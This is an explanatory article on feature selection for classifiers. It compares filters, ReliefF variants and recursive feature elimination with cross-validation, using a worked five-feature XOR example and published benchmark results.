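# Feature selection and interpretable classifiers: which methods reveal the features that matter

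## What feature selection is and when a feature matters

Feature selection means keeping some of a dataset's input variables, called features, and discarding the rest when building a predictive model. It is used mostly in supervised machine learning, where an algorithm learns from past cases with known outcomes, called labels, to predict the outcomes of new cases. In a medical dataset, the features might be a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and the label might be whether a physician diagnosed heart disease. A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "disease" or "no disease".

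*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives three reasons to select features: better predictions, faster and cheaper models, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. Understanding is harder to measure than accuracy or cost, and judging it depends largely on what it means for a feature to matter.

### Training data and held-out data

A learning algorithm builds a classifier from training data, but the classifier's accuracy on that data is a poor guide to its accuracy on new cases. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) gives an example in which patient records include social security numbers. Each number is unique, so it alone determines every diagnosis in the training data. FOCUS, an early algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features sufficient to determine every training label, would select only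 the social security number. A classifier built on it would fail on new patients, because their numbers don't appear in the training data.

The remedy is to test on held-out data, meaning cases that the algorithm did not train on. Cross-validation does this while still using every case for training. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) describes a version that splits the training data into n parts of about equal size and trains n times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it. The estimated accuracy is the average of the n results. With 100 patients and five parts, each round trains on 80 patients and tests on the other 20, so each patient is tested once.

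When the cross-validation score also guides the choice of features, a search that tries hundreds of subsets may find one that happens to suit these particular patients. Kohavi and John therefore judge the final classifier on a separate test set not used in the search.

### Selecting features or transforming them

Feature selection shrinks a dataset by keeping some features unchanged and dropping the rest. Another way to shrink a dataset is to build new variables from the old ones. Principal component analysis, the standard technique of this kind, replaces the features with weighted sums of them that preserve as much of the data's variation as possible. One component might be 0.6 times age plus 0.5 times weight plus 0.6 times blood pressure, after putting all three on a common scale. Unlike age, this sum has no familiar meaning for a physician, and computing it still requires all three measurements.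 Urbanowicz, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Relief-Based Feature Selection*, note that most such constructions leave the original features unrecognisable, which makes the resulting model harder to interpret.

Selection should also help explanation because it leaves less to explain. Kohavi and John ran C4.5, an algorithm that builds decision trees (classifiers that ask a sequence of questions about the features), on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features. The tree contained 15 questions, five of them about irrelevant features, and it misclassified 24.3% of cases. With only the relevant features available, the error fell to 11.1%. On real credit-card applications, John and colleagues found that selection cut the tree from 44 nodes to 16 and slightly improved its accuracy.

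They add that smaller trees allow a better understanding of the domain. That is plausible, but they counted nodes and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

A selection method has to get its evidence about the features from somewhere, and the usual classification goes by the source.

A filter scores features from the data alone, for example by their correlation with the label, before the final classifier is trained. Filters are fast, and any classifier can use the result. Their weakness, which Kohavi and John stress, is that they ignore how the selection will affect the classifier. Many filters score features one at a time, but they don't have to. FOCUS examines whole subsets, and ReliefF, which compares each case with its nearest neighbours, can pick up some combinations.

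A wrapper trains a classifier repeatedly on different subsets of features and keeps the subset that does best on held-out data. It treats the learning algorithm as a black box, so it works with any algorithm, but all that training takes a lot of computation. A dataset with d features has 2^d subsets, which is 32 for five features and more than a billion for thirty, so practical wrappers search only a small part of them. Forward selection starts with no features and adds them one at a time, while backward elimination starts with all of them and removes them. Recursive feature elimination with cross-validation (RFECV) works backward.

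An embedded method selects features while fitting the classifier. A decision tree selects the features it splits on. The lasso, a linear model with a penalty on the size of its weights, drops features by setting their weights to exactly zero.

All of these are in common use. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 scoping review, found that 92 of the studies it covered, a little under half, reported selecting features. Wrappers appeared in 46 of them, filters in 30 and embedded methods in 23, with some studies using more than one. Another 25 trained a model, ranked the features by their importance in it, and cut the list at a threshold. This procedure fits none of the three families well, because it relies on a trained model, as a wrapper does, but need not compare subsets. Selection by Shapley values, which divide credit among features, can work the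 same way.

### Three meanings of "matters"

*Null importance* (2026) lists five things people may mean when they call a feature relevant: it is associated with the outcome, it adds information beyond the other variables, it improves prediction, it changes a fitted model's output, or it has a causal effect. Three broader senses are enough for judging selection methods. First, a feature may carry information about the label. Second, a particular classifier may use it, so that redrawing the feature's value at random sometimes changes the prediction. Third, the feature may cause the outcome, so that intervening on the feature would change the outcome.

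Gene activity in cancer shows how all three can differ. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, give the example of transcription factors, genes that often play a part in the development of cancer but are present in such small amounts that microarrays, the instruments that measure gene activity, detect them poorly. A classifier may leave them out for that reason alone. A gene whose activity changed only because the tumour was already there would not cause the cancer, but it could give a strong, clean signal for a classifier to use. If a second gene's activity rose and fell in exact step with the first, it would carry the same information, so the classifier would not need it.

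*Feature salience* (2026) explains that a feature can predict a label equally well whether it causes the label, results from it or shares a cause with it, and that classifiers trained in the ordinary way generally cannot tell these cases apart. A selected feature is therefore not necessarily a cause of the label. Some causal questions can be answered from purely observational data, but this requires dedicated methods.

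### Strong and weak relevance

Kohavi and John's definitions concern information. Their yardstick is the Bayes classifier, an ideal that knows the true probabilities and always predicts the most probable label. Write Y for the label, X for the feature in question and S for all the other features together. X is strongly relevant if there are values x, s and y, with P(X = x, S = s) > 0, such that

P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) ≠ P(Y = y | S = s).

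So even someone who knew every other feature could still learn something about the label from X.

X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but there is some subset S′ of the other features, possibly the empty one, and values with P(X = x, S′ = s′) > 0, such that

P(Y = y | X = x, S′ = s′) ≠ P(Y = y | S′ = s′).

Such a feature is informative in some company and replaceable in full company. A feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant.

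Kohavi and John justify using two grades of relevance with an example of five binary features. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of X1 and X2, so it is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. X4 is always the opposite of X2. X3 and X5 are opposites of each other and have nothing to do with the label. Under one earlier definition, a feature is relevant if it shifts the probability of the label when taken alone, which makes none of the five relevant. Under another, a feature is relevant if it shifts the joint probability of the label and the remaining features, which makes all five relevant, even X3, because X3 predicts X5. Using two grades gives a sensible result, with X1 strongly relevant, X2 and X4 weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 irrelevant.

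"Weak" is a misleading term here, because the grades measure how replaceable a feature is, not how much it contributes. X2 supplies half of the rule that determines the label, and it counts as weakly relevant only because X4 can replace it.

Knowing which features are relevant also doesn't settle which ones a given classifier should use. Suppose a label is 1 when X1 and X2 are both 1, or when X3 is 1. All three features are relevant. But if the classifier can only express a single chain of "and" conditions, its best option is to use X3 alone, which is right in seven of the eight equally likely cases. Adding either of the other features makes it less accurate. Even the ideal classifier can ignore a strongly relevant feature, contrary to what Kohavi and John thought. Nilsson and colleagues give the counterexample of a feature x between 0 and 1, where the probability of a positive label is x/2.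 That probability never exceeds one half, so the best prediction is always "negative", whatever the value of x. Someone who wanted the probability itself would still need x.

### The five-feature example

Real datasets come without an answer key. *Objective-Induced Bias and Search Dynamics in Multiobjective Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2026) calls the lack of a ground truth for the best subset a central challenge of the field and turns to constructed data for that reason. A variant of Kohavi and John's puzzle is small enough to work out by hand. It has five features, each 0 or 1:

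- A and B are independent fair coins, and the label Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.
- C agrees with Y 80% of the time, whatever the values of A and B.
- D is a copy of C.
- E is noise, another fair coin with no connection to anything.

For example, A and B could be two genetic variants that cause a disease only when a person carries exactly one of them, C could be the result of a lab test that is right four times in five, and D could be a duplicate entry of that result.

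Each combination of A and B has probability 0.25, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5. The case A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 has probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the same case with C = 0 has probability 0.05.

A is strongly relevant because it changes the probability of Y even when all the other features are known. For example, when B = 0 and C = D = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.8 whatever the value of E, because B alone is uninformative and C is right 80% of the time. Learning that A = 1 raises the probability to 1. By symmetry, B is also strongly relevant. C is not strongly relevant, because A and B together determine the label. But when no other features are known, C = 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, so C is weakly relevant, as is its copy D. E is irrelevant because it never changes the probability of Y, whichever other features are known.

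The best achievable accuracy is therefore 100% for the eight subsets that contain both A and B, 80% for the 18 that lack A or B (or both) but include C or D, and 50% (chance) for the remaining six. Adding A to C doesn't improve accuracy unless B is also included.

In standard terminology, C has a main effect because it is informative about the label by itself. A and B have no main effect and matter only through their interaction, which is the information they provide about the label in combination. C and D are redundant with each other, and both are redundant once A and B are known.

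D is completely redundant only because it is an exact copy. Guyon and Elisseeff consider two features that each separate two classes equally well, with class averages 2 units apart and independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the features keeps the classes 2 units apart but shrinks the noise by a factor of √2, so a classifier does better with both than with either alone, even though they look interchangeable. Urbanowicz and colleagues therefore advise caution in removing features that only seem redundant.

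### The smallest sufficient set and the full list

A Markov blanket of the label is a set of features such that, once their values are known, no other feature changes the label's probabilities. All five features together trivially form a blanket. The useful kind is a Markov boundary, a blanket from which no feature can be removed, although writers often say "blanket" for both. In the example, the boundary is {A, B}. If the data also contained a copy of A, there would be two boundaries, one with A and one with the copy. A would no longer be strongly relevant, and neither would the copy.

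Nilsson and colleagues prove that the boundary is unique and consists of exactly the strongly relevant features if every combination of feature values is possible. They argue that measurement noise makes this condition hold in most practical problems. The condition fails when one feature is an exact copy of another.

They also separate two easily confused goals. One is to find the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification, which in the example is {A, B}. The other is to find every relevant feature, which gives {A, B, C, D}. A clinic that wants a short checklist may want the small set. A biologist looking for every gene connected with a disease wants the full list, and shouldn't use a method that drops a gene because another one duplicates it. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) makes a similar point about explaining trained models, where it can be legitimate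 to credit several correlated inputs even if a minimal subset would drop some of them.

The full list is much harder to find than the small set. When no combination of values is impossible and data are plentiful, one can find the small set by removing each feature on its own from the complete set and checking whether accuracy drops. This check happens to work in the five-feature example, even though the data include a copy: removing A or B lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, and removing C, D or E doesn't change it. But if the data had included a copy of A, the check would have found that A and the copy could each be removed, and removing both would have made the classifier much less accurate. No such shortcut exists in general for the full list. Nilsson and colleagues prove that a feature may be relevant only in combination with one particular subset of the others, and that this could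 be any subset, so a guaranteed answer requires searching them all.

### What a one-at-a-time filter finds

The simplest filters score every feature separately and keep the top of the list. A common score is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. For C, the two pairs in which feature and label match have probability 0.4 each and the two mismatched pairs 0.1 each, while P(x)P(y) is always 0.25. The sum is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. For A, all four pairs have probability 0.25, every logarithm is zero, and so is the score. Other common scores give the same order.

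| Feature | Accuracy alone | Correlation with label | Mutual information | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 bits | strong |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0 bits | strong |
| C | 80% | 0.6 | 0.28 bits | weak |
| D | 80% | 0.6 | 0.28 bits | weak |
| E | 50% | 0 | 0 bits | none |

A filter set to keep two features keeps C and D, which limits the classifier to 80% accuracy, when A and B would have made it perfect. Keeping more features doesn't help much. A, B and E tie at zero, so in a real sample chance decides their order, and a filter that keeps four of the five features still loses A or B about two times in three. Guyon and Elisseeff build a continuous version, with four clouds of points at the corners of a square and opposite corners sharing a class. The classes overlap completely along either axis but separate easily in the plane. Guyon and Elisseeff warn against filtering out unpromising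 features before running a more sophisticated method.

The scores are exactly zero because of how the example was designed, and most real interactions probably leave some trace in the individual scores. But a feature like C can also mislead methods other than filters. John and colleagues built a dataset whose label depends on four features in combination, then added one irrelevant feature and one decoy that matches the label 75% of the time. Tree-building algorithms put the decoy at the root because they also choose the first split by evaluating each feature on its own, and the resulting trees were less accurate than trees grown without the decoy. Backward elimination reduced C4.5's error on this dataset from 18.8% to zero.

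In the five-feature example, the result depends on the direction of the search. Forward selection picks C or D first and then stops, because no single addition improves on 80%. Backward elimination starts with both A and B present, so removing either one causes a clear loss.

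## ReliefF: scoring features by nearest neighbours

A filter that scores each feature by itself gives A and B a score of zero. Relief, a filter that Kira and Rendell introduced in 1992, also gives each feature one score, but it can detect interactions without searching combinations of features because it compares cases that are nearly alike. If two patients match on almost everything but have different diagnoses, the few features on which they differ are good candidates for explaining why.

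### How Relief scores a feature

Every feature starts with a score of zero. The algorithm picks a case at random, called the target, and measures its distance to every other case by adding up the differences between the two cases on all the features, as Urbanowicz and colleagues describe in their review of the Relief family. On a feature with categories, two cases differ by 0 if they have the same value and by 1 if they don't. On a numerical feature, the difference is the gap between the two values divided by the feature's range. If ages in the data run from 30 to 80, a gap of 20 years counts as 0.4.

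Relief then finds two neighbours of the target: the nearest case with the same label, called the nearest hit, and the nearest case with the other label, called the nearest miss. A difference between the target and its hit suggests that the feature has little to do with the label, so the feature's score goes down. A difference between the target and its miss suggests the opposite, so the score goes up. For a feature X, a target R, its hit H and its miss M, the update is

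W[X] := W[X] − diff(X, R, H)/m + diff(X, R, M)/m,

where m is the number of targets. Dividing by m keeps the final score between −1 and 1.

The review works through a dataset of eight cases, one for each combination of three binary features. The label is the XOR of the first two features, and the third is noise. When the target is (1, 0, 1), whose label is 1, the nearest hit is (1, 0, 0). It differs only in the noise feature, so that feature loses a point. Two misses, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), tie for nearest. Each differs from the target in a different interacting feature, so both of those features gain half a point. After each of the eight cases has been the target, the interacting features have 4 points each and the noise feature has −8. Dividing by eight gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −1.

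### More neighbours and more classes

Relying on a single neighbour is risky because one wrong label or odd measurement can reverse an update. *Estimating Attributes* (Kononenko, 1994) extended Relief to handle noisy data, missing values and more than two classes. Its versions were lettered A to F, and the last became the standard, which is why the method is called ReliefF. ReliefF averages over the k nearest hits and the k nearest misses, usually with k = 10. It also uses each of the n cases as a target once, whereas Relief drew a random sample.

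With more than two classes, ReliefF looks for k misses in every class other than the target's and weights each class by how common it is:

W[X] := W[X] − Σⱼ diff(X, R, Hⱼ)/(nk) + Σ_c [P(c)/(1 − P(class of R))] Σⱼ diff(X, R, Mⱼ(c))/(nk).

Here c runs over the other classes, and j runs over the k neighbours in each. If half the patients are healthy, 30% have one disease and 20% have another, then a healthy target's misses from the two diseases get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If ReliefF didn't take neighbours from each class, the misses might all come from the disease that most resembles good health, and a feature that identifies the other disease would get no credit.

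### The same five features, scored three ways

In a large sample from the five-feature example, where the label is the XOR of A and B, every possible combination of values occurs many times. A target's nearest hits are therefore exact duplicates of it and don't lower any feature's score. Its nearest misses differ from it only in A or only in B, in equal numbers, because changing either one is enough to change the label. A and B score 0.5 each, and C, D and E score 0. C, the lab test, scores 0 even though it predicts the label 80% of the time, because a target whose test was right has nearest misses with the same test result, which was wrong for them.

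Now suppose that k is so large that every case counts as a neighbour. The score becomes a plain difference between two probabilities:

W[X] = P(X differs | different labels) − P(X differs | same label).

Two cases with different labels differ on C if the test was right for both or wrong for both, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Two cases with the same label differ on C if the test was right for one and wrong for the other, which has probability 0.32. So C scores 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and so does its copy D. A differs half the time in both kinds of pair, so it scores 0, as do B and E.

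Between these extremes, one can count the nearest half of each class and break ties at random.

| Neighbours counted | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest half of each class | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.20 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

ReliefF finds the smallest sufficient set when it uses a few neighbours, but when it uses all of them it finds the same features as a one-at-a-time filter. The review explains that if the neighbours don't have to be near, Relief scores closely track the measures that such filters use. Comparing near neighbours reveals the interaction because it holds the other features roughly constant. Among cases that agree on B, a change in A always changes the label. The middle row, which uses half of each class, happens to separate all four relevant features from the noise, but the best k depends on the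 data, so half is not a general rule.

*Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining* (Urbanowicz, Olson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the bottom row of the table. With k = 100 on datasets of 200 cases, split evenly between two classes, every case was a neighbour of every other, and ReliefF failed to find two-way interactions in any configuration of that size. With 400 to 1,600 cases, k = 100 worked well, and on noisy data it could do better than k = 10.

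Irrelevant features also distort which cases count as nearest, even with a small k. Suppose the example had 100 more features like E. Two random cases would differ on about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of 5, while a difference in both A and B would add only 2 to the distance. With 10,000 such features, the standard deviation would be 50, and A and B would hardly affect which cases are neighbours. The nearest hits would then differ from the target on A almost half the time, as the nearest misses do, and A's score would shrink towards zero.

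One remedy, TuRF, runs ReliefF repeatedly, dropping the lowest-scoring features after each round and recalculating distances from those that remain. Another, VLSReliefF, runs ReliefF on many random subsets of the features and keeps each feature's best score. It can find an interaction between two features only if both are in the same subset. If each subset holds a tenth of the features, about 1 in 100 subsets will contain both, so VLSReliefF needs about 300 subsets for a 95% chance that at least one does.

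### Variants by neighbourhood and weight

Most later versions drop k and use the distances in the data to define the neighbourhood. In the table, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between all pairs of cases, while μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from a single target i to all other cases.

| Method | Cases that count as near | Weight of each |
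|---|---|---|
| ReliefF | the k nearest in each class | equal |
| SURF | closer than μ | equal |
| MultiSURF | closer than μᵢ − σᵢ/2 | equal |
| SWRF | closer than μ | falls with distance |
| MultiSWRF | closer than μᵢ | falls with distance |
| MultiSWRFDB | closer than μᵢ − σᵢ/2 | falls with distance |

The last three come from Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection*. In SWRF, a neighbour at distance d has the weight

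w = 2 / (1 + exp(4(d − μ)/σ)) − 1,

which is 0.96 for a case one standard deviation closer than average, 0.76 at half a standard deviation, and 0 at the average distance. MultiSWRF uses each target's own μᵢ and σᵢ. MultiSWRFDB shifts the curve so that the weight reaches zero at μᵢ − σᵢ/2. "DB" stands for dead band, the zone of middling distances that the method ignores.

A star on a name, as in SURF*, marks a version that also scores far cases, with the signs reversed. A difference from a far hit raises a feature's score, and a difference from a far miss lowers it. This reversal suits two-way interactions, such as one between features A and B. Two cases with the same label differ on both features or on neither. Near hits tend to match the target on both, while far hits tend to differ on both. Misses differ on exactly one, at any distance. Far hits therefore differ from the target on A more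 often than far misses do, so scoring them with reversed signs raises A's score further.

The same calculation lowers the score of a main effect. C differs more often in misses than in hits among both near and far cases, so reversing the signs for the far cases cancels the near cases' contribution. If the nearest half of each class counts normally and the other half counts in reverse, A and B keep their average score of 0.34, while C and D fall from 0.32 to −0.04.

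The same problem affects three-way interactions. When the label is the XOR of three features, the nearest hits differ from the target on none of them and the nearest misses differ on one. The farthest hits differ on two and the farthest misses on all three. Misses differ more than hits in both the near and far groups, and the far cases again cancel the near ones.

### What the benchmarks found

Researchers had developed and tested the starred methods on two-way interactions, and did not notice that the methods missed main effects until the 2017 benchmark. Urbanowicz and colleagues compared 13 selection methods on 2,280 simulated datasets with known predictive features, mostly modelled on genetic data. They called the failure of SURF* and MultiSURF* on simple main effects their most dramatic and unexpected finding. In the same paper, they introduced MultiSURF, which is MultiSURF* without the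 far scoring.

They also tested random forests, which average many decision trees and rank features by their importance in the trees. The forests found two-way interactions among 20 features but not among 1,000, where the Relief methods still found them.

Most of the 2017 datasets had only 20 features, which made some methods look better than they were. In *Assessing the limitations of relief-based algorithms in detecting higher-order interactions*, Freda, Ye and colleagues (2024) repeated many of the tests with more features. On noise-free data with 20 features, ReliefF with k = 10 reliably found the features of a four-way XOR. Its success rate fell at 40 features, and at 100 ReliefF did about as well as ranking the features at random.

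Freda and colleagues had hoped to detect such interactions by ranking features by the absolute value of their scores, because features in four- and five-way interactions had often scored strongly negative in the 2017 benchmark. This helped with four-way interactions, but only in clean data with about 20 features. It made the ranking worse when one pair of features mattered for three quarters of the cases and another pair for the rest. The second pair scored close to zero and the noise features slightly below zero, so without the signs, noise could rank above features that mattered.

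In the 2026 benchmark, the broadest so far, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues simulated 77 configurations, with 30 datasets of each, varying the kind of effect, the number of cases and features, and the noise. Geneticists measure the strength of the signal as heritability, the share of variation in the outcome that the genetic features account for. In the core two-way tests, which had 100 features and 200 to 1,600 cases, heritability ranged from 0.05 to 0.4. Most of the interactions were "pure", meaning the features had no main effects, as with A and B.

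The table gives the average rank of the predictive features on a scale from 1 (top) to 100. A perfect method would score below 2 in both columns. The main-effects column is calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Two-way interactions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSWRFDB* | 9.9 | 19.5 |
| MultiSURF* | 10.1 | 21.5 |
| SWRF* | 10.2 | 43.9 |
| SWRF | 12.1 | 1.4 |
| MultiSURF | 12.1 | 1.4 |
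| MultiSWRFDB | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| ReliefF, k = 10 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| ReliefF, k = 100 | 18.4 | 1.5 |
| Mutual information | 49.6 | 1.4 |
| Random order | 51.2 | 51.2 |

Far scoring improves the average rank on two-way interactions by about two places but worsens it by 18 or more places on main effects. The gain comes from the harder datasets, since MultiSURF and MultiSURF* both had a median rank of 2 on two-way interactions. A starred method makes sense for someone who has already dealt with main effects and is looking only for interacting pairs, but for anyone else it risks discarding the features that are easiest to find.

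The gap widens as features are added. On a main effect with a heritability of 0.4, mutual information and all the unstarred methods in the test ranked the right feature first even among 100,000, while the starred methods did no better than chance with 10,000 or more. The starred methods did better on two-way interactions. With 1,600 cases and the same heritability, most of them ranked both interacting features almost perfectly among up to 8,000 features, compared with up to 2,000 for most unstarred methods. At 100,000 features, no method could reliably place both interacting features even in the top three quarters of the list. Kazemi-Nia and colleagues recommend adding a procedure such as TuRF when there are more than 10,000 features.

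Small neighbourhoods are better for detecting three-way interactions. On a noise-free three-way XOR, ReliefF did very well with both k = 10 and k = 100, MultiSWRFDB did well, and SURF and every starred method failed. No method reliably found four- or five-way interactions. The starred methods also failed on a problem with nine classes, regularly ranking the predictive features at the bottom.

Kazemi-Nia and colleagues recommend MultiSWRFDB, one of their own methods, for general use, but the evidence for preferring it to MultiSURF is weak. SWRF, MultiSWRF, MultiSURF and MultiSWRFDB were within 0.05 of each other in average rank across two-way interactions and main effects combined. MultiSWRFDB's advantage comes from the three-way interactions, which were tested in two configurations and 60 datasets. The evidence for replacing ReliefF is stronger, at least for two-way interactions, where ReliefF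 ranked four to six places below the newer unstarred methods.

The benchmark also shows why simulations with known answers are useful. The developers of the variant μ-Relief had reported that it outperformed ReliefF, SURF* and both MultiSURF versions, based on how well classifiers performed when trained on the selected features. When Kazemi-Nia and colleagues checked the feature rankings against the known answers, μ-Relief did no better than chance on noisy two-way interactions, although it was the best method for three-way ones. They suggest that the original test data contained too little interaction to reveal the problem. Their own datasets have the opposite bias, since pure interactions are probably harder to find than most real ones, and they list tests on real data as future work.

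### From scores to a selection

ReliefF produces a ranked list, and someone still has to decide where to cut it. Kira and Rendell argued that an irrelevant feature should score zero or less on average and a relevant one more than zero. They proposed keeping every feature that scores at least τ, with

0 < τ ≤ 1/√(αm),

where α is the acceptable probability of keeping an irrelevant feature and m is the number of targets. For 1,000 targets and α = 0.05, the upper limit is 0.14.

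The limit comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is therefore very cautious. With 10,000 irrelevant features, α = 0.05 would allow 500 of them through on average. Lowering α to 0.0001 to allow only one through raises the limit to 3.2, which no feature can reach because scores cannot exceed 1. A high threshold can also exclude predictive features, because in very noisy data even these score close to zero, as Freda and colleagues found.

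Urbanowicz and colleagues mention permutation testing in their review as a possible solution, which would adapt the threshold to the data. It repeatedly shuffles the labels to break any connection with the features and reruns the algorithm to see how high the scores get by chance. *STatistical Inference Relief (STIR) feature selection* criticises the early methods for their heuristic thresholds and arbitrary numbers of neighbours, and proposes formal statistical inference for Relief scores.

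Many users keep as many features as the next step of the analysis can handle. The 2026 results give some idea of how many to keep. Most methods put both partners of a two-way interaction in the top 500 of 10,000 features at least 80% of the time. Cutting the list to 500 helps with further computation, but 500 features are too many for a person to read as an explanation.

The list may also contain duplicate features. C and D have the same score in every row of the five-feature table, so any threshold that keeps one keeps the other. This is fine if the goal is a full list of relevant features, but making a short list requires a separate step to remove duplicates.

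Copies can also distort the distances. If the data contained a copy of A, a change in A would add 2 to the distance between two cases, and a change in B would add only 1. With few neighbours, the nearest misses would all differ in B. B would score 1, and A and its copy would score 0, although the label can't be determined without either A or its copy.

A score also doesn't show why a feature ranks high. A and B have equal scores in the first row of the table, but the output doesn't show that they interact with each other, or distinguish an interaction from a main effect. Determining this requires a later model.

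Finally, the scores are not in units of classification error. The review gives an example with three binary features, F, G and H, in which the label is 1 when F is 1 and at least one of G and H is 1. In large samples with a few noise features added, Relief scores F at about 0.75 and G and H at about 0.19 each. These scores are the shares of label changes that each feature accounts for, with credit split when more than one feature could have made the change. F's score is about four times G's, but removing F lowers the best achievable accuracy by 37.5 percentage points and removing G lowers it by 12.5, a ratio of three to one.

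## Recursive feature elimination with cross-validation

Unlike ReliefF, recursive feature elimination (RFE) takes its scores from a trained classifier and uses them to decide which features to discard. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) introduced the method in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* to find small sets of genes for diagnosing cancer. Their two datasets had 7,129 gene measurements from each of 72 leukaemia patients and 2,000 from each of 62 colon tissue samples.

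### Train, rank, drop and retrain

RFE repeats three steps until no features remain:

1. Train the classifier on the remaining features.
2. Score each feature by its weight or importance in the trained classifier.
3. Remove the feature with the lowest score.

The order of removal, read backwards, gives a ranking. Guyon and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes a weighted sum of the features,

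D(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

and assigns a case to one class if D is positive and to the other if D is negative. Training looks for weights that leave the widest possible gap between the classes. The score of feature i is its squared weight, wᵢ². Removing the feature means setting this weight to zero. If the other weights stay the same, the training cost J changes by about

½ (∂²J/∂wᵢ²) wᵢ².

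For a linear SVM, J is half the sum of the squared weights, so the second derivative is 1 for every feature, and ranking by this change is the same as ranking by wᵢ². The features need a common scale first, because recording age in days instead of years would make its weight about 365 times smaller.

The formula estimates the effect of removing one feature but is a poor guide to removing several, so RFE retrains after each removal. Guyon and colleagues illustrate this with five features, two of them copies of x₁ and three of them copies of x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are equally useful. Copies share their weight, so each copy of x₁ gets 1/4 and each copy of x₂ gets 1/6. Training once and keeping the top two features would keep both copies of x₁ and lose x₂. RFE removes one copy of x₂, retrains, finds four weights of 1/4, and ends up with one copy of each. On the colon data, RFE consistently did better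 than a ranking from a single round of training, particularly for small sets of genes.

RFE is a form of backward elimination that needs much less computation. With 2,000 genes, it trains 2,000 classifiers, while ordinary backward elimination trains about two million because it tries every possible removal at each step.

### How cross-validation sets the number of features

RFE produces one feature set of each size but does not choose between them. RFECV chooses the size by cross-validation. By default, the implementation in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, splits the training data into five parts (*RFECV* documentation, version 1.5). For each part, it runs RFE on the other four and scores the classifier for each set size on the part left out. It averages the five scores for each size and picks the size with the highest average. Then it runs RFE again on all the training data,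 stops at that size, and fits the final classifier to the remaining features.

The best cross-validation score applies to a number of features rather than a particular set. If the best number is seven, the five runs may have selected five different sets of seven, and the final run may select a sixth. Scoring the final set on the data used to select it doesn't solve the problem. *Feature Selection with Recursive Feature Elimination with Cross Validation*, the manual page for an R implementation, warns users not to report that score as the final model's performance.

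### The five-feature example with two classifiers

In the five-feature example, where the label is the XOR of A and B, a linear SVM trained on a large sample gives A and B weights of zero. Swapping 0 and 1 in both A and B leaves the label and the other features unchanged, so any weights on A and B would do equally well with their signs reversed. Because the SVM's objective function is convex, the average of the two solutions, which gives A and B weights of zero, is at least as good. The same argument applies to E. C and D share a total weight of 2, so each gets 1. RFE therefore removes A, B and E, then either C or D, leaving the other, and accuracy is 80% at every feature-set size.

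A decision tree, by contrast, splits the same data to reduce Gini impurity, which is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of a group's cases with the label 1. The whole dataset has an impurity of 0.5. A split on C leaves each branch with an 80/20 mix of labels and an impurity of 0.32, a reduction of 0.18. Splitting next on A removes nothing, but then splitting on B removes the remaining 0.32. A tree that keeps splitting until every branch is pure is therefore 100% accurate, while one that stops when no single split helps stays at 80%.

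The usual importance score is the total impurity that a feature's splits remove. In the tree just described, B scores 0.32 and A scores zero, although neither is useful without the other. If the tree splits on A first in one branch and on B first in the other, each scores 0.16. Either way, at least one of them scores below C's 0.18. RFE usually removes D and E first, and then removes A or B before C. Accuracy is 100% with the three remaining features and 80% with the next two. RFECV never evaluates {A, B}, so the smallest perfect set it can return is {A, B, C}. Ordinary backward elimination would select {A, B}, because it would test removing C and find no loss in accuracy.

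Gene rankings on the colon data also depended on the classifier inside the wrapper. Normal colon samples tend to contain more muscle cells than tumour samples, so muscle genes can separate the two groups without revealing anything about cancer. Guyon and colleagues ran RFE with three linear classifiers, and each reached 100% cross-validation accuracy with some number of genes. The highest-ranked smooth-muscle gene was 41st with the SVM, fourth with linear discriminant analysis and first with a least-squares classifier.

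### Why a flat accuracy curve keeps too many features

Accuracy often rises steeply with the first few features and then levels off. Once it levels off, small chance differences decide which number of features scores highest. In *Interpretable feature subset selection*, Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020) ran RFECV with an SVM and five folds on 14 standard datasets. The table shows five of these datasets.

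| Dataset | Features kept | Cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 55 of 57 | almost constant from 20 features on |
| Thyroid | 3 of 5 | equal with two and three features |
| German | 7 of 20 | within 0.5% of that with all 20 |
| Breast cancer | 1 of 9 | the same at every size |
| Titanic | 1 of 3 | the same at every size |

If Spambase's accuracy were truly level from 20 to 57 features, and each of these 38 sizes were equally likely to score highest, RFECV would keep 38 or 39 features on average. It would keep only 20 about once in 38 attempts. The breast cancer and Titanic results show that a flat curve can also produce a very small set when the scores tie exactly. Tripathi and colleagues also report that using two folds instead of five changed the selected features for some datasets.

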